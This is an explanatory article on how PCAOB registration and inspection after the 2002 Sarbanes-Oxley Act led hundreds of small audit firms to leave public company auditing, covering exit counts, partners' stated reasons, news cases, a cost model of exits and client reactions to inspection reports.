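# The exit of small audit firms from public company auditing after PCAOB inspection began

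## What did the 2002 reform require of a small firm auditing public companies?

In July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which put the auditors of US public companies under a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then the profession had policed itself. The Act required any firm that wanted to audit a public company to register with the PCAOB and let it inspect the firm's work. DeFond and Lennox, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than six hundred small firms that left the business instead. It is still debatable whether investors gained from this, and the answer matters for any field where a regulator might start inspecting a small number of checkers, including the few organisations that test AI models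 for safety.

### The audit and its readers

A company's managers prepare its accounts. In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines those accounts to give an opinion on them. The Act applies to audits of "issuers", which are companies subject to the reporting rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The issuer pays the auditor, and the audit committee of its board of directors oversees the work.

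The people who rely on an audit opinion are mostly shareholders, lenders and prospective investors, rather than the auditor's client. George Botic, a PCAOB board member, made this point to small firms in a 2025 speech, *Smaller Accounting Firms’ Vital Role of Protecting Investors*, by quoting an accountant from 1932 on the profession's duties to people who are not its immediate clients.

People who rely on an audit see very little of it. Audit opinions follow a standard wording, so the opinion from a careless audit can read the same as one from a careful audit. The auditor keeps the evidence in its working papers. If the accounts were right to begin with, a worthless audit does no visible harm, sometimes for years.

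Researchers have the same difficulty, so they look for traces that a good or bad audit leaves behind. One is the going concern opinion, an auditor's statement of substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over the next year. Clients dislike getting one, so an auditor who gives it to a failing company has probably withstood some pressure. Another is the size of discretionary accruals. Accruals are the gap between reported profit and the cash that operations brought in. Researchers use a statistical model to predict the gap from the company's activity, and treat the unexplained remainder as a sign of managed earnings. A third is the restatement, a company's later correction of accounts that an auditor had already passed. It is the most direct evidence of the three, but it exists only where somebody found the error. All three measures are noisy. A healthy client never needs a going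 concern opinion, and an unusual business can have large discretionary accruals without managing its earnings.

### Peer review before 2002

For about 25 years, auditors checked each other's work. After a run of scandals in the 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, required every member firm with SEC clients to undergo a peer review every three years. The Public Oversight Board, a private body funded by the firms' dues, oversaw the scheme. By the end, about 1,200 firms belonged to the scheme and audited some 17,000 companies, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

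Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, gathered 1,001 of these reviews from 1997 to 2003. The median firm had 25 staff and one SEC client, and nearly a third had no SEC clients and had joined voluntarily. In 914 cases, the firm under review chose another audit firm as its reviewer. Associations of accounting firms did 73 reviews, and the AICPA's own teams did 14. The AICPA forbade two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that did.

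Reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of working papers and judged the firm's quality control system: how it kept its independence, trained people, chose clients, carried out audits and monitored itself. They could not test an audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. At the end they gave one of four opinions, which the AICPA made public:

| Opinion | Meaning | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weakness | 453 |
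| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 |
| Modified | Serious weaknesses | 34 |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses | 7 |

In one of the adverse cases the reviewer had found five of six audits substandard.

A firm with weaknesses had to write to the AICPA explaining how it would fix them, and a committee could impose corrective measures. Enforcement was weak. According to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the scheme could not subpoena records or witnesses, and at most it could expel a member or apply penalties that members had agreed to accept. Clients penalized weak firms more heavily, as Hilary and Lennox found when they tracked client numbers over the next year. Of the 41 firms with a modified or adverse opinion, 12 had a net loss of clients and two had a net gain. Among the firms with clean opinions,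 29 had a net loss and 60 had a net gain.

So clients learned something from the reviews. Firms with more reported weaknesses were also more likely to have had clients whom the SEC pursued over misleading accounts. But critics called the system "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours", and there is also evidence for this. Reviewers who competed with the reviewed firm, for instance from an office within 50 miles, gave less favourable opinions, so a firm could improve its chances of a good opinion by choosing a reviewer from further away. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. Peer reviewers probably ranked firms fairly well against one another but gave opinions that were far too favourable.

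A review of a large firm brought the peer review system to an end. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave a clean peer review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five biggest firms. Shortly afterward, Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents. The Public Oversight Board was already weak. In May 2000 the AICPA section that ran peer review had refused to pay for the Board's special reviews of whether firms were independent of their clients. The Board voted in January 2002 to disband and had closed by 1 May.

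In its last months, the Public Oversight Board outlined a successor that would have been lenient with small firms. Other audit firms would have continued to review those with fewer than 100 public clients, but the new regulator would have chosen and paid the reviewers. Congress instead assigned all the reviews to the PCAOB.

### Registering

Congress made it unlawful for an unregistered firm to prepare or issue an audit report on an issuer, or to take part in preparing one. There was no exemption for size. The firm with 25 staff and one SEC client had to apply like everyone else, and its application had to include:

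- the name of every issuer it had audited in the past year or expected to audit in the current one, with the fees from each for audit, other accounting work and everything else;
- its quality control policies, and whatever financial information about itself the Board asked for;
- a list of every accountant who worked on its audits, with licence numbers;
- any criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings pending over its audit reports, and any client filings that disclosed a disagreement with the firm over accounting.

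A small firm had to agree in writing to cooperate with any Board request for testimony or documents, and to require the same agreement from its staff as a condition of employment. The Board had 45 days to approve a complete application, reject it or ask for more information. Once approved, the firm had to file an annual report. The public could read the firm's filings, except for proprietary information.

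According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rules Relating to Registration System* (2003), several commenters wanted the consent to be limited by attorney-client privilege and the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. The SEC received sixteen letters on the registration rules from the six largest firms, the AICPA, the state licensing boards, and foreign governments and professional bodies. None came from a small US firm. The warnings about the burden on small firms and further consolidation in the profession came from the foreign commenters.

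Registration fees were trivial for small firms. The PCAOB (2003) charged $500 to register a firm with 1 to 49 issuer clients and $3,000 for 50 to 100, compared with $390,000 for a firm with more than a thousand. Its current schedule, in *Application Fees*, still lists a $500 fee for a firm with fewer than 50. Registered firms also owe an annual fee, but public companies and broker-dealers pay most of the regulator's costs through a levy, which was $306 million for 2026 according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The greater burden of registration on a small firm was the paperwork and exposure to the oversight that followed.

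Congress also told the Board to write standards requiring firms to keep working papers for at least seven years and to have a second qualified person review each audit before the firm issued its report. The AICPA scheme had already required a second review, but now a federal regulator could punish a firm for skipping it.

### Being inspected

The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The Board can change this schedule by rule or order a special inspection at any time. It still uses the 100-issuer threshold to define a "smaller firm". According to the PCAOB's *Information for Smaller Firms*, more than 500 such firms now audit, or play a substantial role in auditing, over 3,200 public companies.

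Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits and review the working papers. They may pick an audit that is in litigation, which peer reviewers could not do. They also assess the firm's quality control system and run any other tests they think necessary. The PCAOB's new standard for quality control systems, QC 1000, is due to take effect in December 2026.

Lennox and Pittman studied 545 inspection reports issued up to the end of 2007. If a firm had only one SEC client, inspectors examined that client's audit. They examined an average of 3.4 audits at firms with 4 to 10 clients and 5.9 at firms with 11 to 99. The median visit lasted four days at firms with fewer than 100 clients and five months at larger firms. Like peer reviewers, the inspectors gave notice before they came.

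The PCAOB employed the inspectors and assigned them to firms. They averaged 12 years in public practice but could not be current employees of an audit firm. Some academics thought the gain in independence did not justify losing some of the up-to-date knowledge that peer reviewers had as practising partners and managers.

After the visit, the firm receives a draft report and may respond, and its response goes into the final report. In the early years, the median report came out nearly eight months after the fieldwork ended. The public part of the report lists, without naming the clients, audits in which the inspectors believed the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Criticisms of the firm's quality control system stay private unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months, in which case the Board can publish them. A firm that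 disagrees with the findings or with the Board's assessment of its fixes can ask the SEC for a review. The inspection papers are also protected from discovery in private lawsuits.

PCAOB reports were stricter in content than peer reviews but less useful to a reader. Of the 545 reports, 250 listed no deficiency. Peer reviews had given an overall opinion on the firm and described its quality control problems, but the public PCAOB reports did neither. Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not move towards or away from firms in response to PCAOB reports, and attributed this to those two omissions. A small firm was therefore less likely to lose clients after a bad inspection than after a bad peer review, at least if it fixed its problems within the year.

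The reform also increased the penalties a firm could face from its regulator. For an ordinary violation, the Board can censure a firm, order training, or impose fines of up to $2 million on a firm and $100,000 on an individual. For intentional, reckless, or repeatedly negligent conduct, it can suspend or revoke the firm's registration, bar people from the business, and impose fines of up to $15 million on a firm and $750,000 on an individual. The Board can also revoke a firm's registration solely for refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

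The Board used these powers sparingly. Mondaq's *An Assessment of the PCAOB's Enforcement Program to Date Under Sarbanes-Oxley* dates the first settled action against a firm to 2005 and counts 45 publicly resolved actions by December 2011. There were probably others, because proceedings are secret until they end. A partner deciding in 2003 whether to register did not yet have this record, but he could compare the maximum fine with the fee he earned from one small client.

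### From the Act to the first inspections

- **30 July 2002.** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act becomes law.
- **25 October 2002.** The SEC appoints the first Board members, three days before the deadline that GAO gives for the appointments.
- **January 2003.** The PCAOB begins operating. Later that year its staff make their first inspections, at the four largest firms.
- **25 April 2003.** The SEC declares the Board ready to do its job, which starts a 180-day clock for registration.
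- **16 July 2003.** The SEC approves the registration rules.
- **22 October 2003.** The deadline for US firms. The Board has approved 598 applications, according to the PCAOB's *Board Approves Registration of 598 Accounting Firms*.
- **May 2004.** The first of the inspections in Lennox and Pittman's sample, which covers small firms as well as large ones.
- **9 June 2004.** Applications reach 912, most of them from US firms, as Accounting Today's *Accounting Board Extends Deadline* (2004) reported. Foreign firms have until July.
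- **End of 2004.** The Board has completed 99 inspections in the year, 91 of them at smaller firms. Compliance Week pointed out that roughly 900 firms were due for inspection, so the Board was moving at about a third of the pace it needed.

The May 2004 inspections came roughly seven months after the registration deadline, so a small firm that quit in 2003 was reacting to the prospect of inspection rather than to an actual one. Lennox and Pittman conclude that the PCAOB used earlier peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12% of those inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. A firm with a bad peer review on public file therefore had reason to expect an early inspection.

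### Other shocks of the same years

Several things besides inspection changed for small auditors between 2001 and 2005, so it is hard to say what drove any one firm out. Andersen's collapse sent its clients looking for new auditors. The disruption was large enough that Hilary and Lennox excluded from their counts every client a firm had gained from Andersen after 1 November 2001. The collapse could bring a small firm new business, but it also showed that a single client could destroy an auditor.

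Section 404 of the Act also required managers to assess their company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts right. The auditor had to report on these controls as well, which added a second examination to the ordinary audit. Law Journal Newsletters (2004) gave 15 November 2004 as the planned start for the matching changes to auditing standards. In 2003, a small firm with small clients could not count on an exemption. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held stock were later exempted from the auditor's part, and *SOX 404(b) exemption effects on auditor changes* examines whether this led them to switch auditors.

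Liability insurance also became more expensive for auditors after the scandals. A firm with only one public client had to recover the higher premium from that client's fee, rather than spread it across a hundred clients as a larger firm could.

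## How many small firms left, when, and what reasons did they give?

About 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies in the years after the Act, most of them before the PCAOB could have inspected them. DeFond and Lennox counted firms with fewer than 100 SEC clients, almost exactly the Act's cutoff between annual and triennial inspection. Wonder's *PCAOB Enforcement of Small Audit Firms*, a research service's digest of the literature, reports that 1,233 small firms were active at some time between 2001 and 2008 and that 607 of them left, mostly between 2002 and 2004.

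Lillywhite, Lyu and Zamani (2017), in *Literature Review of the PCAOB*, report a very similar count by Neil Fargher and his co-authors, who found 618 exits between the Act and the end of 2008. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, dispute DeFond and Lennox's conclusion about the quality of the firms that left but give the same dates for the exits.

### Half of what?

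The 607 firms that left are 49% of the 1,233, but the 1,233 were never all in business at once, so the number of firms in the market did not necessarily halve. In October 2003 Allan Koltin, a Chicago consultant to accounting firms, put the number of firms auditing public companies at 850, according to the news report *Small Accounting Firms Exit Auditing*. His figure fits the old peer review scheme's membership of about 1,200 firms, perhaps a third of which had no SEC clients.

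By May 2004 more than 840 firms had registered with the PCAOB, about 150 of them with no public clients, according to a board member's speech, *The First 500 Days*. That leaves roughly 690 firms auditing public companies, about a fifth fewer than Koltin's 850. If Koltin's figure and the count of 607 exits are roughly right, a few hundred firms must have entered the market while others were leaving. The comparison is crude because the numbers come from different sources, the 690 probably includes some foreign firms, and more firms left after May 2004. Still, turnover was probably much larger than the net decline.

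Many of these firms had very few public clients. Of the 523 inspection reports that Lennox and Pittman studied on firms with fewer than 100 clients, 157 concerned a firm with a single SEC client and another 127 a firm with two or three. These firms had all stayed in the market long enough to be inspected. A firm with one SEC client could lose its whole public practice without its partners deciding to quit, if that client went bankrupt, was bought or chose a bigger auditor.

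Mergers also complicate the count. On 2 January 2004 Anderson Associates resigned as auditor of the company that trades as SVBI because it was joining a larger firm, Beard Miller, as its Baltimore office. The company hired Beard Miller the same day, so Anderson's staff could carry on with the same client under another name. Christensen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *The Audit Quality Effects of Small Audit Firm Mergers*, mention reports of frequent mergers among smaller firms, and Lillywhite and colleagues cite earlier work by two of the same researchers that found many mergers after the Act, both between small firms and with larger ones. A total of the firms that vanish from the list of auditors includes firms that merged, like Anderson, as well as firms whose partners gave up the work. It is safer to treat 600 as a ceiling on the number of firms that chose to quit than as an estimate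 of it.

The PCAOB's register does not help settle this. It grew while firms were leaving, from 735 firms at the end of 2003 to 880 US firms in November 2004. Lillywhite and colleagues noted that the PCAOB inspected an average of 15% of registered US firms a year between 2004 and 2015, although a three-year inspection cycle should cover about a third. They suspected that turnover and firms with nothing to inspect explained the gap. The register shrank sharply after 2010, but most of the firms that dropped off it had done little auditing of issuers, according to *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*.

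Firms were also leaving the AICPA's peer review scheme in these years, but a firm could drop peer review, along with its AICPA membership, and still audit public companies under the PCAOB alone. Lennox and Pittman found 316 peer review reports for 2004, 249 for 2006 and only 11 for 2007. They inferred that many firms did not want both the AICPA and the PCAOB reviewing their work.

A firm could also give up its public clients without closing. Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland (2019), in *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets*, suggest that the firms in DeFond and Lennox's count may have moved their staff to private and nonprofit clients. Consistent with this, they studied nonprofit organisations that spent more than $500,000 of federal grant money and found that the number of audit firms with at least five such clients rose by 26% after the Act. They did not trace individual firms from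 one market to the other, so this remains a plausible guess.

### Most left before any inspection

Before regular inspections started in May 2004, the PCAOB had made only limited ones at the four largest firms, which had consented to them, according to PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms*. Lennox and Pittman's sample shows how the regular programme built up:

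| Year | Regular inspections | Reports issued |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003 | 0 | 0 |
| 2004 | 98 | 0 |
| 2005 | 281 | 173 |
| 2006 | 110 | 206 |
| 2007 | 56 | 166 |

These figures cover firms of every size, though only 22 of the 545 reports went to firms with at least 100 clients. The inspection counts for 2006 and 2007 are too low because they leave out inspections whose reports had not appeared by the end of 2007.

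The table sets an upper limit on how many firms could have left because of an inspection they had been through. If each of the 91 small firms inspected in 2004 had quit immediately afterward, inspected firms would account for 15% of the exits if all 607 had happened by the end of that year, or 20% if only 450 had. So at least four in five of the firms that left in this period had probably never been inspected.

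The true share of inspected firms was probably far below the limit. The PCAOB planned its 2004 fieldwork for roughly May to October, so an inspected firm had only a few months to drop its clients before the year ended. No small firm received a final report until 2005. The PCAOB's only published reports in 2004 covered the four largest firms and came out in August, so a small firm could not learn from a report on another small firm.

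It is harder to tell how exits after 2004 relate to inspections. In early 2005 a PCAOB official told a forum of small firms that the Board still had nearly 500 inspections to complete by 2006 (CFO, *PCAOB prepares to ramp up inspections*, 2005). By the end of 2006 it had finished the first inspections of nearly 500 small US firms (PCAOB, 2007). Some of the firms that left in those years may well have done so after a bad inspection, but the main wave of exits was already over.

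The October 2003 registration deadline forced firms to decide whether to apply, though partners could still put off worrying about an inspection that might be two or three years away. Many waited until the last week or so. *Small Accounting Firms Exit Auditing* reported that only 88 firms had registered about a week before the deadline, compared with 598 by the day itself.

Firms with a poor record could also expect scrutiny when they applied to register, well before any inspection. The Board individually discussed each application from a firm that had failed a peer review, had principals who had faced disciplinary proceedings, or had an unusually large number of SEC clients per accountant.

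If inspection drove out the small firms, it therefore did so mainly because they expected to be inspected. Researchers have to ask the partners how much this fear mattered, because its effect can't be separated by dates alone from that of other pressures in those years, such as insurance costs and the example of Andersen.

### What partners told researchers

Read, Rama and Raghunandan (2004), in *Local and regional audit firms and the market for SEC audits*, asked firms why they had stopped auditing public companies. Auditors had warned in congressional hearings, and in responses to the SEC and GAO, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's new rules would push many local and regional firms out of this work. To see whether this was happening, Read and colleagues examined every auditor resignation between 2000 and 2003, using Form 8-K, the filing in which a public company reports important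 events such as a change of auditor. They found 47 local and regional firms giving up all their SEC audits in the filings for 2002 and 2003, compared with eight in the filings for 2000 and 2001.

Eight firms in two years is the closest figure to a normal exit rate before the Act, and 47 is almost six times as many. But 47 is only about 8% of the 607 exits in the larger count, because the method counts a firm only if it resigned from a client and the client's filing mentioned that the firm was leaving the market altogether. It misses firms whose last client dismissed them and firms that resigned without a public explanation, and it stops at the end of 2003. Unexplained exits and dismissals before 2002 must have been missed in the same way. The sixfold rise is good evidence that something changed but weaker evidence of how big the change was, since companies and auditors may have become more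 careful to explain resignations after Enron.

Read and colleagues then interviewed audit partners at firms that had left. The partners gave three main reasons:

- they expected stricter oversight from the PCAOB;
- professional liability insurance had become more expensive;
- companies that file with the SEC were under closer scrutiny.

The study describes the first of these as a perception, and in 2002 and 2003 it could hardly have been more than that. Lillywhite and colleagues, citing the same study, note that firms did not regard the registration fee as costly, and conclude that the expense of complying with the PCAOB's rules once registered deterred them.

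We cannot tell from the interviews which of the three reasons would have been enough on its own, and this matters for judging inspection. If insurance premiums alone had made a small public practice unprofitable, many of these firms would have left even if Congress had kept peer review. The reasons are also hard to separate in principle, because insurers charge more to cover auditors of public companies when they see regulators and courts paying more attention to those companies. The premiums that partners complained about were therefore partly a result of scrutiny.

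The firms' stated reasons also call for caution because a partner who has stopped auditing public companies has some interest in blaming the regulator. That sounds better than admitting that the firm had lost its clients or the people who served them.

### Four firms in the news

One of the earliest firms to leave was Citrin Cooperman, in New York. Miller-Segarra (2002), in *Citrin Cooperman Ditches Public Audits*, reported its departure on 6 November 2002, two months before the PCAOB began operating. A client's filing had disclosed the news. The firm had fewer than ten public clients, which brought in about 2% of its revenue, and it had audited public companies only since 1997, when it bought a firm that had some as clients. Joel Cooperman, its managing partner, said that he had had doubts about the integrity of the information that public clients supplied, and that the events of the past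 year, beginning with Enron, had settled the decision. He did not cite inspection as a reason. He was also surprised that firms of his size, and smaller ones, were taking on more public companies.

Louis Grassi, managing partner of Grassi & Co. on Long Island, told the press in October 2003 that his firm had given up 40 public clients worth about $1.5 million in audit fees. "People just didn't want to risk their entire career for one bad audit," he said. The fees averaged about $37,500 a year per client, which was small compared with the risk he described.

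Five months earlier, however, *Grassi SEC Client Defects to Marcum & Kliegman* (Miller-Segarra, 2003) had reported that five Grassi partners had left for a local rival, taking about $8 million of audit business with them. Grassi said the figure was $2 million too high and that most of the departing clients were "on life support". Jeffrey Weiner, who ran the rival firm, said Grassi no longer had the expertise to audit SEC clients.

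Weiner had his own reasons for saying so, and the partners may have left because Grassi wanted to drop public work, rather than Grassi dropping it because they left. Either way, some clients kept the auditors they had. Weiner's firm, Marcum & Kliegman, later said it had gained more than 40 public clients from departing competitors, and some of them were probably Grassi's. Grassi's departure is an exit in a count of firms, but much less changed for a client that followed its partner to another firm.

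Good, Swartz, Brown & Berns, a 110-person firm in Los Angeles, gave up about a dozen public clients. Scott Sachs, a partner there, described the companies that came to small auditors as tiny and often short of cash. He thought the extra risk and "the headaches" were not worth it as a matter of business.

Aronson & Co., in Rockville, Maryland, had a similar number of public clients, 12, and decided to keep them. One of its partners had spent more than 100 hours on the registration form, or about eight hours per client. The firm also hired an outside lawyer to advise on how to ask its accountants about criminal convictions without breaking employment law. A firm with one public client would have had a shorter form to fill in, but would have had to cover the expense from that client's fee alone.

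Insurance was a harder problem for Aronson. Only one insurer offered to cover the whole practice, and three others wanted to exclude its SEC clients. Mario Lemme, an insurance broker, said mid-sized firms with public clients could no longer get multi-year policies and often saw their rates double. Lisa Cines, Aronson's managing partner, said the firm kept auditing public companies because the work maintained its technical skills, attracted recruits and helped it keep the respect of its property and government-contracting clients.

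These firms, which talked to reporters, were bigger than most of those that left, but their accounts support the interviews on one point: the partners were weighing a small amount of income against a risk to the whole firm, and the PCAOB was only one part of that risk. CFO reported a view in the industry that many firms also had too few partners and would have to fall back on bookkeeping and other accounting work.

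Koltin expected the number of firms auditing public companies to fall below 100 within two years. He was badly wrong, since the PCAOB had inspected nearly 500 small firms by the end of 2006. At the time of the deadline, though, a well-informed observer could believe that almost all small firms were about to leave the market.

### Registering without any public clients

Some firms gave up public clients to avoid the PCAOB, but Read and colleagues found that many local and regional firms with no SEC clients in 2002 had registered with it anyway. Partners at these firms said they registered mainly to signal the quality of their work to private companies, nonprofits and the people who rely on those organisations' accounts. In May 2004, roughly 150 registered firms, about 18% of the total, had no public clients.

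A firm with no public clients could register with the PCAOB by filling in a form and paying the minimum fee. Before approving the registration, the Board looked at the firm's record, including any failed peer review, but it did not inspect the firm's audits, because the three-year inspection cycle applied only to firms with at least one SEC client. A bank that saw PCAOB registration on such a firm's letterhead might easily have assumed that the PCAOB had examined its audits.

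## When does inspection drive out weak auditors, and when only small ones?

Investors gain when a careless audit firm gives up its public clients, but they gain nothing, and may lose, when a careful firm with only three public clients leaves because their fees don't cover the cost of compliance. A partner at either firm could truthfully tell an interviewer that the firm left because of the PCAOB, so partners' stated reasons don't distinguish the two cases. Writing the firm's decision as an inequality makes the difference easier to see.

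### The firm's decision

A firm stays in public company auditing if

n × m ≥ F + p × L

Here n is the number of issuer clients, m is the yearly margin on each, F is the fixed yearly cost of compliance, p is the chance that a regulator sanctions the firm in a given year, and L is the cost of a sanction. The left side is what the firm earns from its issuer clients, and the right side is what it pays or risks paying to audit them.

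A firm's margin on a public company audit is the fee minus the cost of the audit, including what the same staff could have earned from other clients. Those other clients became more lucrative after 2002. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that public companies suddenly wanted more auditing from a limited supply of accountants, and that fee increases for nonprofit organisations more than doubled. Public work could therefore become less worthwhile for a firm even if its public clients paid as much as before.

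F, the fixed cost of auditing public companies, includes maintaining a quality control system, training staff in the rules for public companies, filing the annual report and preparing for an inspection every three years. A firm with one public client and a firm with eighty both have to do nearly all of this. If F is $40,000, it comes to $40,000 per client at a firm with one client, $4,000 at a firm with ten and $500 at a firm with eighty. Raising F therefore drives out firms with few clients, whether or not their audits are good.

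By contrast, p × L depends on how well the firm audits. Suppose two firms have six clients each, but one gathers proper evidence and the other signs opinions without it. Both pay the same F, but inspectors are much more likely to find something worth punishing at the careless firm, so raising the penalty puts more pressure on it than on the careful one.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented. Each public client brings in a margin of $10,000 a year, compliance costs $40,000 a year, and a sanction would cost the firm $500,000. The yearly chance of a sanction is 1% for a careful firm and 10% for a careless one.

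| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (F) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected cost of a sanction (p × L) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Total to cover | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Clients needed to stay | 5 | 9 |

Inspection can drive out a better auditor and keep a worse one when the better one has fewer clients. Suppose a careful firm earns $30,000 from three clients, $15,000 less than it needs to cover its costs, so it leaves. A careless firm earns $120,000 from twelve clients, $30,000 more than its costs, so it stays even though it faces ten times the risk of punishment.

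With these numbers, every firm with four clients or fewer leaves and every firm with nine or more stays. Quality affects the decision only for firms with five to eight clients. The width of that range equals the difference between the two firms' expected sanctions divided by the margin, or (10% − 1%) × $500,000 ÷ $10,000 = 4.5 clients.

That calculation does not include F. If compliance costs doubled to $80,000, the careful firm would need nine clients and the careless firm 13. More small firms would leave, but inspection would be no better at separating good auditors from bad ones. If L doubled to $1 million, the careful firm would still need only five clients, but the careless firm would need 14. So inspection drives out weak auditors when compliance is cheap and careless firms face much larger expected sanctions than careful ones. It mostly drives out small auditors when compliance is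 expensive and sanctions are rare or mild.

The example probably exaggerates the effect of fixed costs. More than half of the reports on smaller firms that Lennox and Pittman studied were on firms with one to three clients. All of those firms would have left in the example, but they stayed at least long enough for the PCAOB to inspect them. Either F was well below $40,000 for many of them, or they had reasons besides the margin to keep public clients, as Aronson did when it kept its 12 partly to attract recruits.

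### Size also affects the risk of a sanction

Inspectors looked at a much larger share of the audits at very small firms. They examined every audit at firms with one client. Lennox and Pittman's averages imply that they examined 92% at firms with two or three clients, 56% at firms with four to ten, and 22% at firms with 11 to 99. Inspectors were therefore certain to examine a single bad audit at a one-client firm but would probably miss it at a firm with thirty clients. Having many clients did not protect a firm that did all its audits badly, since inspectors would find problems in whichever ones they picked.

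L also varies between firms, and fines are usually the smaller part of it. De Joya Griffith, a Nevada firm, gave up 24 small public companies over two quarters of 2015 and withdrew its registration, according to *Auditor Changes Roundup*, a quarterly count by the research company Audit Analytics. In an SEC case, the two partners the firm was named after agreed to pay $15,000 each and to stop practising before the SEC for at least three years. At the margin in the example, 24 clients would bring in $240,000 a year, so losing the right to audit them would cost far more than the fines.

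But a ban on public work hardly threatens a firm that is close to breaking even on that work, because its public practice is worth almost nothing to it. Such a firm has more to fear from legal bills, the loss of partners' licences, and the loss of private clients who read about the case. Citrin Cooperman earned about 2% of its revenue from public clients, so nearly everything it could lose was in the rest of its business. If a careful firm has a large private practice and would lose $5 million from a sanction, a 1% chance of a sanction each year has an expected cost of $50,000 a year. That is the same as for the careless firm in the example, so the careful firm also needs nine clients to stay. A careless firm that does little except audit tiny public companies may have much less to lose.

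Among firms with similar private practices, p × L selects for quality. But it also pushes out firms with valuable reputations in other markets, and some of those firms are probably among the better auditors.

The PCAOB had publicly resolved 45 enforcement actions by the end of 2011, or only six or seven a year. Even if every action had concerned one of the roughly 500 small firms, their average yearly chance of facing one would have been little more than 1%, so a figure of 10% for p is probably too high for all but the worst firms. In 2003, before any of these actions, partners had to guess p, and a conscientious partner who had studied the new penalties may well have been more frightened than a careless one who had not.

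### Doing better work instead of leaving

A careless firm can also stay and improve. In the example, cutting the risk of a sanction from 10% to 1% saves $45,000 a year. For a firm with twelve clients, improving is worthwhile if the extra work costs less than $3,750 per client. The firm can spend more than that if it can pass some of the cost on to clients.

Evidence on whether firms passed the cost on to clients is mixed. *Audit Firm Inspections and Fee Changes* (2011) examined 1,302 yearly observations of small audit firms' clients from 2003 to 2009. It found that fees rose after inspection for clients of firms with deficiencies, after controlling for client characteristics and the general trend. This would be consistent with firms doing more work and charging for it. Swanquist (2014), in *Client Responses to Non-Compliant Audits*, used inspection reports from 2005 to 2012 and found no evidence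 that the inspectors' findings affected fees.

Exits may also help the remaining firms by allowing them to raise their margin. If it rises from $10,000 to $12,000, the careful firm needs four clients instead of five, and the careless firm needs eight instead of nine. Some careless firms that inspection would otherwise have driven out can then afford to stay.

One early study suggests that careless firms often had enough clients to cover their fixed costs. *PCAOB Inspections of Smaller CPA Firms* (2007) analysed 316 inspection reports issued through July 2006 and found deficiencies at 60% of the firms. These firms were smaller organisations than the others, but they had more public clients and were growing faster. The study suggests that some had taken on more public work than they could handle. Such firms resemble the careless firm with twelve clients in the example.

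However, part of this pattern arises because inspectors read more audits at firms with more clients, which gives them more chances to find a fault. When Lennox and Pittman controlled for the number of audits inspected at firms with fewer than 100 clients, the number of clients no longer predicted how many weaknesses the inspectors reported. The number of audits inspected is a less likely explanation for the faster growth of the deficient firms.

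### Did the firm quit, or did its clients?

In the supply channel, described so far, F, p or L rises and the firm chooses to give up clients it could have kept. In the demand channel, clients avoid the firm because they have learned something bad about it, and n falls until the remaining clients no longer cover its costs. A count of exits includes both, but they have different implications for a regulator. If the demand channel is strong, the regulator can remove weak auditors by publishing its findings, without fining anyone. If only the supply channel works, publication does little, and the outcome depends on compliance costs and penalties.

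Several kinds of evidence could tell the channels apart:

- **Who ended the engagement.** A company changing auditors must disclose whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again, or was fired. The label is useful but imperfect, because a firm that expects to lose a client may resign first.
- **When it ended.** Clients cannot react to an inspection report before the PCAOB publishes it.
- **Where the client went.** Clients looking for a better audit should choose firms with better records. Clients whose auditor has simply quit might go anywhere.
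- **Which clients moved first.** Companies with independent directors or large outside shareholders have more reason to want a credible audit, so they should be the quickest to leave a weak auditor.

Most exits in the main wave must have come through the supply channel or from causes unrelated to inspection, because clients had no inspection reports on small firms until 2005. A bad peer review could have driven clients away before then, but few firms had received a seriously bad one. The demand channel could matter only later, once clients had reports to read.

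### What clients did after a bad report

Lennox and Pittman followed audit firms for 12 months after each report and counted the clients each firm gained and lost through dismissals. They left resignations out of their main tests because good auditors also resign from risky clients.

| Weaknesses in the report | Firms with a net gain of clients | No net change | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
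| None | 21.4% | 67.7% | 10.9% |
| One | 20.3% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Several | 32.2% | 33.6% | 34.2% |

Firms with several weaknesses had both more client gains and more client losses, probably because many of them were larger and had more clients to gain or lose. Firms with clean reports were about twice as likely to have a net gain of clients as a net loss, while firms with several weaknesses were slightly more likely to have a net loss. These differences fit the demand channel, but they were too small to distinguish from chance, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for a firm's size, its earlier gains and losses, and its peer review record.

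Later studies did find a reaction, perhaps because they looked separately at the worst findings. *When the PCAOB talks, who listens?* (Abbott, Gunny and Zhang, 2013) sorted the reports on small firms into three levels, from best to worst: clean reports, reports in which inspectors criticised the auditor's work, and reports in which inspectors believed that the client's accounts broke accounting rules and the auditor had missed it. Clients of auditors at the worst level were more likely to dismiss their auditor and hire another small firm with no such finding.

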